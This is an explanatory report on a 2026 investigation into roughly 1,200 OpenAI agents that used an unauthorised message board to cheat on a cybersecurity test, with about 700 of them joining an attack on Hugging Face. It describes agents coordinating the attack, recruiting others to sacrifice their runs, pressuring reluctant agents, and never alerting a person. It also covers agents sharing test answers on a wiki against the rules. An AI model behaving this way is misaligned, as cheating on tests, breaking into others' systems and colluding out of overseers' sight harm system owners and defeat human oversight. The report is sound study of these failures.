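The second, much larger case involves a message board that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used without authorisation in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test that included many impossible tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

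The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they state otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. One investigator half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They found errors in the model's analysis, expect that others remain, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

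The setting was also unusual. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this model ran with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

### How one agent came to hand out the work

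The board started with a request for help from an agent that couldn't solve its task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, which let it run for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

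The newcomer thought too many agents were duplicating work, so it began to assign tasks, though nobody had appointed it. It probably gained influence because it had the founder's notes and would still be running after many others had finished. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. These estimates are rough because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

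Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half. Still, an agent can clearly influence many more agents than it contacts directly.

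Explicit coordination made up a small part of the traffic. The table covers messages from 7 to 13 July that the investigators could classify, excluding files.

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

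The investigators sorted messages mostly by their opening words, so some of the requests may also have assigned work. Even so, the agents seem to have sent far more messages to share what they knew than to give one another instructions.

### HOLD, VETO and owner

The agents also developed conventions for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait or leave something alone, and VETO to object to a plan. They called the agent responsible for a piece of work its owner. These conventions resemble permissions, but no software enforced them. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to follow it anyway.

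In one case the system worked well. Agent B owned a shared file, which disappeared while B wasn't answering messages. Agent D had a copy, but the team had agreed that only one agent should make changes. D found that another agent had once waited a while before acting in a similar situation. D tested its copy, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over and left the file alone.

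Another agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied, so it went ahead. Silence counts as consent only if the others have had time to read the message. If an agent that would have objected checks for messages once every ten minutes, it has about a 7% chance of seeing the proposal within 40 seconds.

An agent could also use a veto to prevent harm. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another refused because it considered this an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But consent from other agents didn't make the rest of the work legitimate, because none of them could authorise the use of systems that belonged to someone else.

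Some agents nevertheless treated the board as an authority. When one agent saw an exposed secret key, it called on the other agents to contain the problem and did not tell a person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what the others were doing, but none did.

On 13 July, an agent also reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Others had already worried about impostors. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones.

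### Asking agents to give up their own tasks

Some of the agents' experiments could end an agent's run or prevent it from completing its task. The coordinator told several long-running agents to recruit others for these experiments. The recruiters looked mainly for agents with little budget left, since those had the least to lose.

Some agents took the risk willingly. One said it would try an experiment that might crash its system, then never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others concluded that its run had ended for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, the agent that approved an experiment told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed after considering it.

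KAM1196A was more reluctant. It promised to run an experiment because it reasoned that it should obey the collective, but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning shows that it didn't want to waste its remaining budget but thought fairness required it to go ahead. It seems to have run the experiment, although the investigators couldn't confirm this.

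Recruiters also targeted agents that weren't about to finish. One agent with a very large budget left objected that stopping early would forfeit its chance. Others urged it to sacrifice its run at once, and it decided that this was rational because its chance was probably close to zero already.

Whether a sacrifice like this benefits the group depends heavily on what the recruit gives up. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of producing a discovery that raises 200 other agents' chances of success by 2 percentage points each. The expected gain is

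0.1 × 200 × 0.02 = 0.4 successes

An agent that gave up a task would help the group if it had only a 5% chance of success, but would do more harm than good if it had a 90% chance.

The recruiters thought that many agents had already ruined their chances, but they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. Wijk and colleagues believe these agents could still have received full marks, because they already had a way to cheat that would have worked. So the other agent may have been badly wrong when it told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose.

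The recruiters seem to have shared this mistake, so the published evidence doesn't show that they lied. Reminding an agent of its promise is ordinary pressure. Telling a reluctant agent that its sacrifice would certainly save hundreds comes closer to manipulation, because the agent had no way to check the claim and little time to find one. A false deadline can have the same effect. One agent predicted from very little evidence that a wave of system restarts was coming and persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but the restarts didn't come when it said they would.

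One agent was the first to propose a type of risky experiment, and several others tried it at their own risk. The agent that proposed it also prepared to run its own version, but cancelled it minutes before finishing its task because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed what the others would learn.

### Why the others went along

The coordinator couldn't punish the other agents or take away their access, so its authority depended on them choosing to follow it, as Burgess's promise theory would predict. But they may not have seen this as much of a choice. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how that training might have affected what happened.

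Most of the agents seem to have joined the attack because they thought it might help them with a problem they all shared, rather than because they were told to. The investigators had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one label for each. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring, 25 as having received an assignment or following a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or return a favour. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully.

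Agents rarely traded favours explicitly. In one of the few examples, an agent asked another to watch its task for a particular change and offered to do the same in return. Most agents shared what they found without asking for anything, and the investigators didn't notice agents trying to free ride.

Reciprocity also can't easily explain the sacrifices. An agent whose run is about to end can't later receive a favour in return or benefit from a good reputation. In their reasoning, the volunteers instead cited the benefit to the group, and some called their decision altruistic. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Mother Jones, was struck by this "rational sacrifice". The sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds, since many volunteers believed their own tasks were already lost.

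### What happened when the coordinators' runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

This is weak evidence that the group needed its leaders to function, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, and the others had less reason to continue once the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. By 13 July, another agent was coordinating much of the remaining work, so the group could replace a leader as informally as it had acquired the first one.

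Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that no single agent could have reached, but they can't tell how much of the organising helped and how much was a distraction. The agents spent days on a problem they had largely imagined. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so none could come back and tell the others that a simpler answer would have been enough.

### Sharing answers without a leader

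Agents with simpler goals may not need a coordinator. Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to look up answers on the web within strict time limits and weren't allowed to post anything there, but they shared answers on an old German-language wiki under more than 3,700 names.

Many of the agents had to answer questions that others had already answered, so an agent could help the rest by posting its answers, and nobody had to decide who would do what. The investigators believe that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they can't show why an agent that had finished a question would help others with it.

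Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered. Agents that share a goal don't always agree on how to reach it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematics problems, in which some cheated and others didn't.
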